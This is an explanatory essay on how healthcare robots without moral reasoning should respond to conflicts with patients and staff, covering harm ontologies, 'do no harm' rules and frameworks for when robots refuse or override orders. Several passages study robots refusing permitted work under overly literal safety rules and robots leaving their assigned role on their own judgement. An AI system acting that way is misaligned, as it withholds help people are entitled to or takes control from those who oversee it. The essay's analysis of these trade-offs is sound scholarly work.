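# How healthcare robots that cannot reason morally should act in conflicts with people

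## What is the problem, and what can these robots not do?

A healthcare robot is a machine that senses, moves or speaks where care is given and carries out some of its tasks without a person directing each step. The term covers surgical, rehabilitation, delivery, nursing and social robots. A robot is in conflict with someone present when its programmed task is incompatible with what that person wants, orders, believes or needs.

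Suppose a robot brings an evening blood-pressure tablet to an 80-year-old woman in a hospital bed. She looks at the tablet, says she does not want it and turns to the wall. The robot has another delivery waiting.

If the robot leaves, it in effect treats the woman's refusal as a decision, although she may be feverish and unaware of what she is refusing. Asking again may remind her of something she forgot, but a third or fourth request puts pressure on someone who cannot walk away. Calling the nurse takes the nurse from another patient and implies that the woman's refusal does not count until a member of staff has heard it. If the robot stands still, she goes without the tablet and the next patient waits. A nurse at the bedside would notice that she took the same tablet yesterday without complaint, ask what was wrong, and use her answer to judge what to do. A robot may be unable to do any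 of this, but it still has to respond to her refusal.

### Healthcare robots in use in 2026

Hospital robots that work without supervision mostly fetch and carry. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, was working in 25 American hospitals in early 2026, according to its maker's count in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Three Moxis move linen, medication and patients' belongings around Cedars-Sinai, a 900-bed hospital in Los Angeles, and call the lifts themselves. The rival Relay robot also opens badge-controlled doors and finds its way through corridor traffic unaided, once a staff member has swiped a badge, loaded a locked bin and entered a destination. Its manufacturer, Relay Robotics, claims in *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) that a 2025 pilot had a 99.8% success rate at 50 deliveries a day, which is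 about one failed delivery every ten days.

Some robots now work closer to patients. The news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命* that the two-armed Nurabot has taken wound-care kits and health leaflets to bedsides at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. The hospital's deputy head of nursing hoped it would later recognise individual patients and help to move them. 聯合新聞網 also reported, in *鴻海攜手北榮拓展智慧醫療…調配化療藥不再全靠人力 每日省下6小時*, that at a Taipei hospital one robot prepares chemotherapy drugs, another carries them, and a third checks the patient's identity and the doctor's order. A nurse confirms the handover. Neither article describes a robot giving a patient a drug without a nurse. A robot that NEURA Robotics launched on 30 September moves hospital beds, but only empty ones, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026)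 studied how robots might fit into nursing and concluded that they are for now best suited to "auxiliary and background roles".

Surgical robots are numerous, but few of them act alone. Suppliers sampled by the International Federation of Robotics sold 8,400 in 2025, over 50% more than the year before (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) covers the 49 robots that the American regulator cleared between 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 42 moved only under the surgeon's continuous control, four could carry out preprogrammed actions within one task, and three could draw up a plan for the individual patient. One of those three mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3 of 5 for autonomy, whereas Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026),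 in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling at level 4. They disagree more about the scale than about the machine, because both describe a surgeon supervising the cutting. Gumbs and colleagues add that a cardiac pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses and acts for years with no clinician involved. But a pacemaker never has to respond to an order or a refusal, so how little supervision a machine needs is a poor measure of how much moral judgement its job requires.

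Many studies of robot ethics concern more capable machines than these. Their robots talk with a patient about a refused drug, judge her state of mind and choose what to do next, and often exist only in a short written story that participants read. Research prototypes fall somewhere between the two. The robot in *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* is 175 cm tall and partly humanoid, but its developers limited it to giving information and moving supplies. Studies of imagined robots are good evidence of what people would want from such a machine, but weak evidence of what any existing robot would do or how a patient would react with the robot in the room.

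### Five kinds of conflict

The conflicts fall into five kinds, which differ in what it would take to settle them.

The woman who turns away her tablet is refusing care. The right response depends mainly on her decision-making capacity, meaning her ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. A patient with that capacity may usually refuse even life-saving treatment.

People may give a robot harmful or improper orders. A tired junior doctor might tell a delivery robot to bring ten times the usual dose of insulin, or a visitor might tell it to open the drug drawer. To respond well, the robot would need to know whether the order is a mistake, a trick or a request for an unusual but justified treatment.

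Two people who give a robot conflicting instructions may both mean well. For example, a physiotherapist has scheduled a walking-aid robot to get a man on his feet at ten o'clock, but the ward nurse, who has just seen his blood pressure fall, tells the robot to leave him lying down. What matters here is who knows more about the patient at that moment, not who has the higher rank.

In a disagreement about facts, the robot's record contradicts a person's memory. For example, a home robot's log shows that a man took his heart tablet at eight, but he is sure that he did not and asks for another. He may have forgotten, or the robot may have detected the compartment opening and logged it as a dose taken. A double dose and a missed dose also carry different dangers.

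The fifth kind is competition for space or attention. For example, a robot carrying blood samples and a porter wheeling a patient to the operating theatre may meet in a corridor too narrow for both.

Real cases can belong to several kinds at once. If the woman had said "I've already had it", she would have been making a factual claim as well as refusing. A robot programmed only to respect refusals would have left without checking the medication chart, which might have shown whether she was right.

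### Corridors and wards

Delivery robots routinely compete with people for space, seemingly the most trivial of the five conflicts, and field researchers have observed it. In 2008 Mutlu and Forlizzi published an ethnographic study of a delivery robot in two parts of a hospital, an acute medical ward and a maternity unit. Staff on the medical ward hardly tolerated the robot because it interrupted their daily routine, according to the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*. The maternity staff came to regard it as a useful colleague. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference to working conditions in the maternity unit, where emergencies were rarer, staff had fewer things to do at once, and a maintenance worker was always on hand to load the linen.

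One 2008 study of two units does not show how staff receive today's robots, but its main lesson has held up. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) reviews newer trials, including pilots in three European hospitals and a six-month comparison of robot and manual delivery. It concludes that results from one hospital do not transfer directly to another with a different workflow and resources, because layout and handoff procedures matter too much. The scoping review *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* covers 40 studies of robots in hospitals and lists seven barriers to their use, including "loss of control and authority" and more practical ones such as fit with existing workflow.

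Engineers have mostly treated encounters between robots and people in hospital corridors as a problem of avoiding collisions. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* describes a staged test in which a person walked slowly ahead of the robot and deliberately refused to give way. The robot stopped, waited, crept forward and stopped again. The robot also ran in a 2,000-bed Chinese hospital, carrying drugs from the central pharmacy to a nurses' station through halls that fill with people. Stopping is safe for the person in front but delays the drugs, so a rule of always giving way implies a judgement about whose need can wait, whether or not the engineers saw it that way.

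That judgement gets harder when the ward is busy. Participants in the design study *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) described emergency departments where trolleys line the walls and even nurses have to walk sideways. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) includes a test scenario in which a robot and a person start from opposite ends of such a corridor. In the easier version, with a wide, uncluttered corridor, the robot usually got past without a collision, but its designers admitted that it needed to get better at anticipating blockages.

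Makers are now adjusting how readily their robots yield. In the announcement of Moxi 2.0 by Diligent Robotics (2026), the company's head, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first version often had to move conservatively, and that the new one can move with more confidence "without compromising safety". This is the company's own claim. Even if it is right about safety, people will have to step aside more often for a robot that yields less, and a nurse who must keep doing so has a complaint that collision statistics don't measure.

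### Moral behaviour without moral reasoning

A transport robot can behave considerately, for example by stopping behind a slow walker, without any moral reasoning. Moral behaviour here means conduct that meets moral standards, however the agent arrived at it. Moral reasoning means recognising which features of a situation matter morally, weighing them, and being able to justify the result, even in a case that nobody foresaw. A robot that lacks moral reasoning can still do the right thing as long as it meets only situations its designers had in mind.

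The philosopher James Moor drew finer distinctions, sorting machines into four classes by the role ethics plays in how they work. An ethical impact agent is any machine that does good or harm, intended or not, such as a cart that saves a nurse an hour's walking or blocks a fire exit. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, so that it avoids certain bad outcomes without representing them as bad. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical considerations and chooses an action accordingly, as a program would if it scored the harm of a missed dose against the intrusion of another reminder. A full ethical agent can make ethical decisions too, but it also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans are ordinarily thought to. A machine can belong to more than one class. Moxi and Relay are ethical impact agents, and their obstacle sensors make them implicit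 ethical agents as well.

The line between behaviour and reasoning is hardest to draw for the explicit agent, which weighs considerations and can show the calculation behind its result. But it weighs only the considerations someone has listed for it. If the woman refuses her tablet because she has just learned that her husband is dead, a program that lists only harm and intrusion will compute an answer that leaves out the most important fact. Language models are not confined to such a list, but whether they can reason morally is disputed.

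### Ethics for robots, and the search dog

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish two sets of questions that are often grouped together as "robot ethics". The ethics of robots covers what people should do, such as whether a hospital should send a robot to a confused patient and how staff should use it. Ethics for robots covers the rules that should govern the robot's own conduct when no person is overseeing it, such as what it does in the seconds after the woman says no. Hutler and colleagues argue that designers cannot answer this second set of questions by copying human morality into a program, because human morality depends on abilities that robots lack.

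Hutler and colleagues call these robots "semi-autonomous agents". Autonomy here means the ability to carry out tasks in new surroundings without complete outside control, not the patient's right to decide about her own care. A semi-autonomous agent has some of this ability but lacks an adult's moral agency. Young children also lack full moral agency, but parents teach them by example and expect them to grasp the underlying principles one day. Current robots will not develop this understanding, so Hutler and colleagues worry that a robot trained on dilemmas written for people would learn the wrong lesson. For example, a human nurse may sometimes be right to challenge a patient whose decision does not seem fully her own, but it does not follow that a robot should challenge the decision or even judge how far it is the patient's own.

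Their better comparison is a trained search-and-rescue dog. Nobody expects the dog to choose between a victim with a greater chance of surviving the day and one with more years ahead of her. Its trainers could teach it a rule to use in place of that judgement, perhaps to go to children before adults, and they would be responsible for choosing the rule. On this view, people should likewise do the moral thinking beforehand and train the robot to act in ways that fit its abilities.

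The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Hutler and colleagues point out. Dogs evolved alongside people over thousands of years, and trainers have long-tested methods suited to what dogs can and cannot learn. Nothing comparable exists for robots. Many robots, however, far exceed a dog in computing power, and some may exceed it in reasoning. Unlike a dog, a robot can also speak, so it could mislead a patient who asks why she needs a tablet. Poor training affects only one dog, whereas Moxi 2.0 draws on a model that learns from the whole fleet, so a fault acquired in one hospital could spread to others. The comparison is a sound warning against expecting a robot to perform triage because it does simpler work well, but it is much less useful as a guide to training robots.

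### Four principles without a ranking

Anyone who does the moral thinking in advance needs a standard. Medicine usually uses the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for patient autonomy requires carers to honour the patient's decisions. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, and nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harming her. Justice requires a fair distribution of care, including the carers' time.

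Beauchamp and Childress gave the principles no fixed order. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another that matters more in that case, and how much each matters depends on the details. A fixed order would cause problems. If patient autonomy always came first, carers would have to honour the refusal of a delirious man who thinks his antibiotics are poison. If beneficence always came first, they could force tablets on a competent adult for her own good. Putting nonmaleficence first would also cause problems, though Hutler and colleagues observe that practising clinicians often give it a special status. They describe a surgeon who could save a patient's limb with a risky operation, and they accept that nonmaleficence alone would count against operating, even though the patient might gladly take the risk.

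In the case of the refused tablet, the principles conflict. Patient autonomy favours leaving the woman alone, while beneficence favours asking her again. Justice is also relevant, because the robot might call a nurse away from a sicker patient. How much each principle counts depends on what the tablet is for, how clearly the woman is thinking, and who else needs help that evening. A nurse can find these things out and weigh the principles at the time. If a robot cannot, someone has to weigh them in advance, without having met the patient.

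## Is "do no harm" enough of a rule?

Nonmaleficence looks like the easiest of the four principles to build into a machine. An iron that switches itself off after a while prevents burns without weighing any considerations, and Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* treats such safety features as the simplest form of machine morality. Hutler and colleagues use "do no harm" as their test case because almost any ethics for healthcare robots would include it. If designers have trouble with this rule, they can expect trouble with others too.

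Under Hutler and colleagues' version of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm", a robot should avoid directly harming people within a specified scope of responsibility. Suppose a robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre and a frail man with a walking stick is in its way. A robot programmed to maximise expected welfare would push past him if the patient in theatre stood to gain enough, but one that followed nonmaleficence would not, because the rule forbids harming one person even to protect many others. Hutler and colleagues regard the rule as a minimum standard for acceptable conduct and expect a complete ethics for robots to contain more.

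### The Partnership Principle

Hutler and colleagues apply a doctor's rule to robots because of the clinician's own duties. A nurse who may not injure a patient herself cannot escape that duty by sending a robot. She can meet it by steering the robot carefully, but once the robot acts without her, she has to rely on how it will behave. Hutler and colleagues therefore propose the Partnership Principle, under which a person may not work with an autonomous robot on a task unless she knows or reasonably believes that it will not violate her own moral, ethical or legal obligations. Nonmaleficence, the duty to do no harm, is the baseline of a clinician's obligations, so she may give a robot a potentially harmful task only if the robot will keep to that duty.

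Hutler and colleagues give a pragmatic and a moral reason for the principle. The pragmatic reason is that partners with different rules fail to coordinate, as in Immanuel Kant's story of a murderer who comes to the door looking for the owner of the house. A servant lies that the owner is out, but the owner has meanwhile slipped out of the back door, and the murderer catches him behind the house. Something similar could happen in a hospital if a nurse told a violent man that his wife was not on the ward, and a robot that always answered truthfully gave him her room number. The moral reason is that people should not pass their dirty work to a subordinate with looser standards.

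The pragmatic ground is weaker than the moral one. In Kant's story a prediction goes wrong, but a nurse can predict a robot whose rules differ from hers as long as she knows what they are. The moral ground, however, implies that a robot needs other rules besides "do no harm." A nurse must also keep her patient's confidences, so if she may not delegate a task to a robot that would injure him, she also may not delegate one to a robot that would read out his diagnosis in the corridor.

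Hutler and colleagues allow an exception for trivial harm. If Atticus's robot vacuum cleaner bumps into Betty's toe, he has arguably not broken his duty not to kick her. If his self-driving car runs over her foot, he is morally responsible unless he could reasonably believe that the car followed the principles that bind a human driver. They concede that this standard may be very hard to meet. It is hard to meet in hospitals too, because a night nurse cannot inspect a robot's software and has to trust its maker's and the hospital's tests. It is also not always clear which harms are trivial, since a bump that Betty hardly notices could knock over a man on crutches.

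### Asimov's First Law

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to "allow a human being to come to harm," as Scientific American words it. Hutler and colleagues object that this blurs the line between nonmaleficence and beneficence. The distinction matters in practice because a duty to prevent all harm has no obvious limit. For example, a robot delivering insulin that followed the First Law literally would abandon its round to stop a visitor from going outside to smoke.

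Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026) describes Asimov's laws as primarily a literary device and finds "few if any efforts" to implement them. Winfield (2025) describes one such effort. He and his colleagues gave a small robot a simple version of the First Law and had a second robot play a person heading for a hole in the ground, represented by a marked danger zone. In one trial, the first robot left its path and intercepted the second in every run. But that trial involved only one danger and one potential victim. *Beyond Asimov* argues that the laws are difficult to apply to real robots because of conditions that this test lacked, including limited resources in changing surroundings and people in different roles pursuing several goals at once.

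The public may still expect robots to step in. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found in two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, that people apply different moral norms to robots and humans. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz report three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction. A patient's family may not care whether a robot caused his fall or only failed to prevent it.

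### How far the robot's responsibility reaches

Even a rule that covers only the harm a robot causes requires someone to decide which harms those are. Hutler and colleagues call this the robot's "sphere of responsibility", and it depends on the robot's abilities as well as its assigned task. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can detect the fall. Hutler and colleagues use "robot responsibility" to mean only which harms the robot must take into account. They do not suggest blaming the robot, with the anger and demands for apology that people direct at a person who is at fault.

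Once a robot has begun a task, leaving it unfinished can count as doing harm. Hutler and colleagues hold that if a robot assisting in surgery fails to remove a sponge from the wound, it has caused the infection that follows, not merely allowed it.

This is persuasive for the sponge but harder to apply to the woman who refuses her blood-pressure tablet. If the robot's task is to bring tablets to the bedside, it has finished when it arrives, and a missed dose is not its responsibility. If the task is to make sure patients take their tablets, leaving her without one looks more like leaving the sponge. Her medical risk is the same either way, so whoever defines the task has settled much of the moral question, perhaps without realizing it.

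Hutler and colleagues suggest using personal injury law as a guide. They think a robot might be responsible for reporting signs that a patient's mental health is in danger, or for stopping a young child from swallowing a small object. The law can help with familiar cases such as these, but designers have to decide what a robot is responsible for before anyone is injured, and courts usually settle responsibility afterward.

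### A hot drink and a trembling hand

A robot must also recognise a harm before it happens. Hutler and colleagues propose a "harm ontology", a systematic catalogue of the ways people can be harmed. One of them is developing it as a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link represents a relation between two things. Computer vision identifies objects and their attributes, as well as people and their vulnerabilities, and the graph connects the attributes to the vulnerabilities. On this approach, an object is dangerous only in relation to someone it could harm. As the roboticist Pappas puts it in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not.

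Suppose a man with a tremor, sitting in a day room with visitors, asks a robot for tea. The robot's camera detects a full, steaming mug and the man's shaking hand. Software first has to turn this into simple statements. *EMBGuard* (2026), which concerns guardrails for robots, uses triplets of subject, predicate and object, along with states such as "hot" or "wet". Here they would record that the mug contains tea, the tea is hot and the man has a tremor. The graph adds general knowledge: a shaking hand spills an open drink, and hot liquid burns skin. Together these facts link the mug to a scald on the man's lap. If his steady-handed neighbour asked for the same mug, the robot would find no such link and could hand it over.

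The robot could respond in several ways, and a complete graph would find a possible harm in each:

| What the robot does | Relevant attribute | The man's vulnerability | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands him the full mug | Hot liquid, no lid | Tremor, skin that burns | A scald |
| Brings a lidded beaker | Looks like a toddler's cup | Self-respect in front of visitors | Embarrassment |
| Lets the tea go lukewarm | Unpleasant to drink | Drinks little already | Dehydration |
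| Refuses to bring tea | No drink at all | Cannot easily make his own | Thirst, loss of control |

Researchers have ways of rating some of these risks. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark for hazards that depend on the scene, annotators score how likely an accident is if the robot carries out its instruction, from 1 (a necessary condition is missing) to 5 (harm is unavoidable). They score severity separately, and a 3 means property damage or an injury such as a minor cut. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates tasks a robot should reject outright from hazards it can avoid while doing the task, for example by not carrying liquids above electronics. The tea is an avoidable hazard. A robot that can make this distinction might half-fill the mug, while one with only a prohibition would refuse.

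Embarrassment is much harder to score than a scald. Hutler and colleagues want the ontology to include financial, emotional, dignitary and cultural harms. They cite evidence that elderly patients can become as attached to robotic pets as to real animals. A graph could therefore record that the beaker might humiliate the man, but its links alone would not determine how much humiliation is worth accepting to avoid a scald.

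The graph does make it easier for a robot to give reasons. Hutler and colleagues want robots to explain their decisions by naming the harm they avoided. This robot could tell the man that the tea is hot and his hand is shaking. He could then reply that the tremor will stop in ten minutes, when his medication starts to work.

### Moral-scene assessment so far

The harm ontology is part of a larger project that Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, calls moral-scene assessment. The aim is for a machine to identify who in a scene could suffer and what could hurt them. Greenberg, one of Hutler's co-authors, starts from the part of the First Law that forbids injuring a human being. To obey even that part, a machine must be able to recognise human beings and identify what can injure them and how. Ordinary image-labelling software does not assess any of this, and labels a scalpel in the same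 way as a spoon.

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, describe work that traces physical harms through the vulnerabilities of the human body. They mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger at the Moscow Open. They attribute such accidents to engineers usually building machines for capability and leaving the judgement to people. They also argue that people have little reason to expect machines to understand human interests, because machines cannot feel vulnerable. A robot's graph could include the fact that fingers break, but this would not give the robot a person's instinctive alarm at seeing a finger in the gripper.

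*Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) proposes a method for deciding what to put in the graph. It starts with verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe how an injury happens and also imply that it is bad. An analyst unpacking "crush", for example, might list a body part, two hard surfaces and a force greater than the body part can bear, which are the features the chess robot needed to track. Human analysts make these lists, with help from language models, for engineers who build harm ontologies. This should make the catalogue less haphazard, but nobody seems to have published a trial in which a robot used it to protect a patient.

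The robot in *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025) comes closer to a working example. It recognises objects through its camera and places them on a map. Its software adds facts such as "paper is flammable" and checks the result against health and safety rules. If something flammable is touching an ignition source, it identifies a potential fire hazard. But paper is flammable no matter who is in the room, while the danger of the tea depends on the man's tremor, which the camera may miss when his hands are resting in his lap.

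### Telling an incision from a nicked artery

Recognising damage to a body is not enough to determine whether the damage is wrong. A surgeon's incision hurts and requires the patient's consent, but it is not a reason to abandon the operation. Nicking an artery during the same operation is an unacceptable harm. Because the same blade makes both cuts, a graph that linked blades to wounds would flag both.

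Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot must recognise which damage its task permits, but they are less clear about how it should classify that damage. They first call the incision an acceptable harm, then say the robot must recognise that it is not a harm at all. These descriptions require different programs. If the incision is a harm justified by its benefit, the robot has to weigh one against the other, and "do no harm" was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such calculations. If the incision is not a harm, someone has to write an exemption and specify its conditions, such as the right patient, valid consent and a cut within the planned area.

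An exemption of this kind suits surgeon-supervised bone-milling robots, because a planned boundary can replace much of the moral distinction. It works less well when circumstances change. If the patient's heart stops, the next planned cut is still inside the boundary, but a surgeon would know not to make it.

Most nursing has no such boundary. Washing, turning or lifting a patient means applying force to the body, and the right amount varies from person to person. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) tested safeguards on models that generate forceful robot movements from images and text. In two case studies, the safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with human body parts. A robot that avoids bruising a patient by never pressing on her back also cannot help her sit up.

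### Who may settle the trade-offs

Even if a robot identified every harm correctly, someone would still have to decide which ones to accept. Hutler and colleagues regard some of these decisions as political and give the example of facial recognition and privacy. A robot that recognises faces is less likely to give one patient's tablets to another, but it also scans visitors without their consent. Hutler and colleagues recommend that researchers first study what the people affected need and value, and that society then decide through democratic institutions. More than one policy may be acceptable.

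This is a good reason not to leave such choices to a manufacturer's engineers, but only some of the trade-offs are suitable for legislation. A parliament can decide whether hospital robots may store images of faces, for example, but it should not decide whether a particular man should drink his tea from a beaker.

### When every option harms someone

Suppose a lifting robot is halfway through moving a man from his bed to a chair when he cries out that his shoulder hurts. Continuing or lowering him back onto the bed will hurt him, and stopping will leave him hanging in the sling. The rule against causing harm counts against all three options, so the robot needs a way to find the least harmful one.

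That requires a measure of harm, but there is no agreed definition of harm to base it on. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, observe that no definition philosophers have tried can handle all the known examples. Suppose a robot gives a patient a fatal overdose minutes before an unrelated haemorrhage would have killed him. Most people would say that the robot harmed him. But one obvious definition, which compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, implies that it didn't, because he ends up no worse off.

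*Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, shows that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will fail to identify harmful actions in some situations. The paper formally defines harm using causal models, which represent what would have followed from a different action. It also shows that standard machine-learning algorithms that cannot compare an action's results with those of the alternatives are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their surroundings. This is a serious concern for hospitals, where a robot may train on one ward and work on another.

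The problem gets harder when an action affects several people. Beckers et al. find in *Quantifying Harm* that the natural method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. With enough patients waiting for their tea, for example, this method could favour leaving one man on the floor. Beckers et al. discuss alternatives from decision theory, but any robot that adds up harms across people again lets the interests of many outweigh an injury to one, which Hutler and colleagues' version of nonmaleficence forbids.

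### When a competent adult accepts the risk

The man with the tremor might tell the robot that he has always drunk hot tea from a china cup and intends to continue. Hutler and colleagues accept that a robot may not be responsible for harm that results from a competent adult's own risky behaviour, because people should be free to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them. This exception works well enough if he picks up the cup himself. But if the robot hands him the cup and he scalds himself, it has helped to cause the injury, and the rule against directly causing harm seems to apply again.

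The exception also applies only to competent adults, and the same paper expresses doubt that robots should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous. The robot therefore cannot work out from "do no harm" whether to give him the cup. Staff who know him could discuss the risk with him and record that he may have his tea as he likes it. The robot could then serve it based on his decision and their judgement.

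## When should a robot refuse an order?

When staff record that a man may have his tea hot, they are in effect giving the robot an order. The simplest policy would be for the robot to obey every order from staff. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, set out principles for regulating robots in the real world. A version that Winfield, one of the group, posted for comment as *draft ethical principles of robotics* describes robots as "multi-use tools" and humans as the responsible agents. If a delivery robot is a tool, it should not question a nurse's orders. The nurse is trained and can see the patient, and if her order turns out badly, her colleagues know whom to ask about it. A robot that questions her order can also be wrong, and then it is less clear who made the mistake. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, similarly points out that replacing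 human agency with a robot's may affect how people assign responsibility.

But the same draft asks for robots that comply, as far as practicable, with the law and with rights such as privacy. A robot that obeys everyone cannot do that, because orders can be mistaken, malicious or ill-informed. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safe robot must sometimes refuse for these reasons. The tired doctor's tenfold insulin order is a mistake, and the visitor at the drug drawer may be a thief. A care assistant who tells the robot to take breakfast to a woman fasting before an operation hasn't heard about the operation, but the robot has enough information to object if it can read her chart.

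Refusal should usually be a last resort. According to Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say no*, a machine should detect the harm an order could cause, try to avoid it, and refuse only if it cannot. A refusal also need not be final. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues point out that people who work together often discover a misunderstanding because one of them says no. They rewrite an Asimov story in which two engineers send a robot to fetch a mineral without mentioning that their lives depend on it. In the original, the robot circles the deposit, unable to choose between obeying the order and protecting itself. In their version, the robot reports the danger, the engineers explain the urgency, and the robot goes to get the mineral.

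### Five tests before accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five tests that an order should pass before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task? A delivery robot does not know how to change a dressing.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do the task, now and normally? This concerns motors and reach, and has nothing to do with a patient's decision-making capacity.
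3. Priority and timing: can it do the task right now, or is it in the middle of something else?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would the task violate any norm, such as a rule against causing harm?

Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it cannot do something. The tests of role and permissibility are more contentious, and Briggs and Scheutz concentrate on those. Their robot combines the two in a rule of logic:

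obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a requested result as a goal if it has an obligation to bring that result about and no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation unless the task is reserved for administrators. In a hospital, a nurse might count as a supervisor and could send the robot for linen, but a visitor could not. Only a pharmacist could make it open the controlled-drugs drawer.

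A safety rule gives everyone permission not to do a task if it could possibly harm any agent, including the robot. The doctor's insulin order would pass the test of role, but it would fail the test of permissibility if someone had given the robot a rule linking that dose to harm. Almost any drug could possibly harm somebody, so a robot applying the safety rule literally would refuse to deliver most of what the pharmacy sends out. Programmers would have to write exceptions for acceptable risks, just as they would to allow a surgeon's incision under "do no harm".

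Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the mechanism with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and said why. The person repeated the order, and it refused again because walking was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The promise counted as an exception to the safety rule, so the robot walked when ordered again.

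Refusals between colleagues ought to work this way, but the robot accepted the promise without checking it. Suppose a robot refuses to help a frail woman out of bed because she might fall, and her grandson says he will hold her. He may be sincere but not strong enough. Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstration a proof of concept, with explanations partly written by hand, and say it needs more systematic testing.

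The role test can also give a poor answer when the roles are clear. Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home resident who asks a robot to come to her room because she needs help. The robot goes, although its job is to stay in the common area, and they count this as a mistake. But that surely depends on what help she needs. If her husband is lying on the floor, it would be wrong for the robot to stay where it is, so it should at least ask her what she needs or call someone.

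### Feasible, safe, acceptable, efficient

Slavkovik and colleagues have the robot check first whether a request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it is acceptable under social, ethical and legal norms, and finally whether carrying it out would be an efficient use of the robot. If the request fails a check, the robot refuses and explains why. The person may then try to override the refusal, and the robot must reconsider.

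The efficiency check covers the robot's other duties and those of the machines around it. For example, a cleaning robot may leave a spill alone because another robot is due to clean that floor later. Slavkovik and colleagues say that Briggs and Scheutz overlooked the robot's own schedule. This seems a little unfair, since Briggs and Scheutz included a test of priority and timing, although they did not develop it.

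Running every order through four checks would slow the robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three ways of deciding when to run them. Designers can list in advance the kinds of order that the robot will always refuse, such as any request for private information. They can set triggers, so that the robot checks an order only if, for example, it interrupts a task or the battery is low. Or the robot can check a random sample of orders and learn from the results which kinds are suspect. Random sampling would be hard to justify on a ward, because until the robot had learned enough, it would carry out any dangerous order outside the sample. Slavkovik and colleagues have not yet turned these proposals into a working design.

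### Which refusals a person may override

Whether a person may override a refusal depends on the robot's reason for it. Applied to hospital work, the answers that Slavkovik and colleagues give look like this:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override? | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The only lift to the pharmacy has broken down |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A man with a tremor wants a full cup of hot tea |
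| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No | A porter wants the robot to speed through a crowded corridor |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | The load would damage the robot's arm |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A nurse wants a diagnosis read out in a shared room |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot will soon clean the spill |

Slavkovik and colleagues let users override moral and legal objections because they see a robot as first of all a tool that extends a person's will. A user may make the robot break a norm if she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. She may also accept a risk to herself, but she may not override an objection when other people are at risk, because they have not consented.

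This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the patient whose diagnosis the robot reads out has not consented either. If the robot should avoid hitting people in the corridor because they have not consented, it should also avoid announcing her illness to strangers, even if a nurse is willing to take the blame afterwards, since that would not protect her privacy.

Slavkovik and colleagues also require different kinds of reasons for different refusals. A robot that could not do a task should report what it tried and what happened. If it refuses for safety, it should give a safety analysis, and if it refuses for efficiency, it should explain which of its duties took priority. If it refuses on moral or legal grounds, it should name the norm and its purpose. To override a safety or efficiency refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and agree to assume liability, though it is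 unclear how much that agreement would count in court. To override a moral or legal refusal, she must also argue her case in a dialogue with the robot. A doctor who is asked to assume liability several times a shift may soon agree without reading the request, as people do with software licences.

### A glass of water and a cardiac arrest

In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water. Another patient nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is too far away to help. The nurse robot goes to the patient in distress instead of fetching the water.

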